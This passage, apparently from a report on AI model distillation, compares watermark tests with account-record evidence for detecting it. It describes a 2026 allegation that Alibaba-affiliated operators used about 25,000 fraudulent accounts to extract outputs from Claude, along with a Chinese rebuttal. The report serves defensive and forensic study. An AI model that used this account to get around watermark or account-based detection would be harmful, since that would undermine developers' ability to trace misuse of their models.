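The false-accusation figures aren't directly comparable, because Nikolić and colleagues' figure is a share of the models they accused, while the others are shares of unrelated models or of tests without the true teacher. Still, a planted watermark allows a much stricter threshold without access to the suspect model's probabilities.

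### What accusers have relied on

In the main public accusations of 2026, the accusers who described their evidence relied on account and network records. Rawat and colleagues say the industry's detection systems rely mainly on such records.

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign than those it had reported in February. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the US think tank SCSP, puts the campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. SCSP calls these figures allegations that have not been independently verified.

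In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to hold back China's AI and noted that distillation is common across the industry. His comments concern Anthropic's motives more than its records. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper by publication.

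The alleged Alibaba campaign, like the earlier ones, predates Claude's watermark, but the mark could help in later cases. A court would probably want both the mark and account records, because the mark can't identify who collected the text and the records can't show what the collectors did with it.

A watermark test is also easier for outsiders to check than private logs. An independent examiner could hold the key, query the suspect model through ordinary accounts and run the same test on unrelated models. The examiner would have to keep the key confidential.
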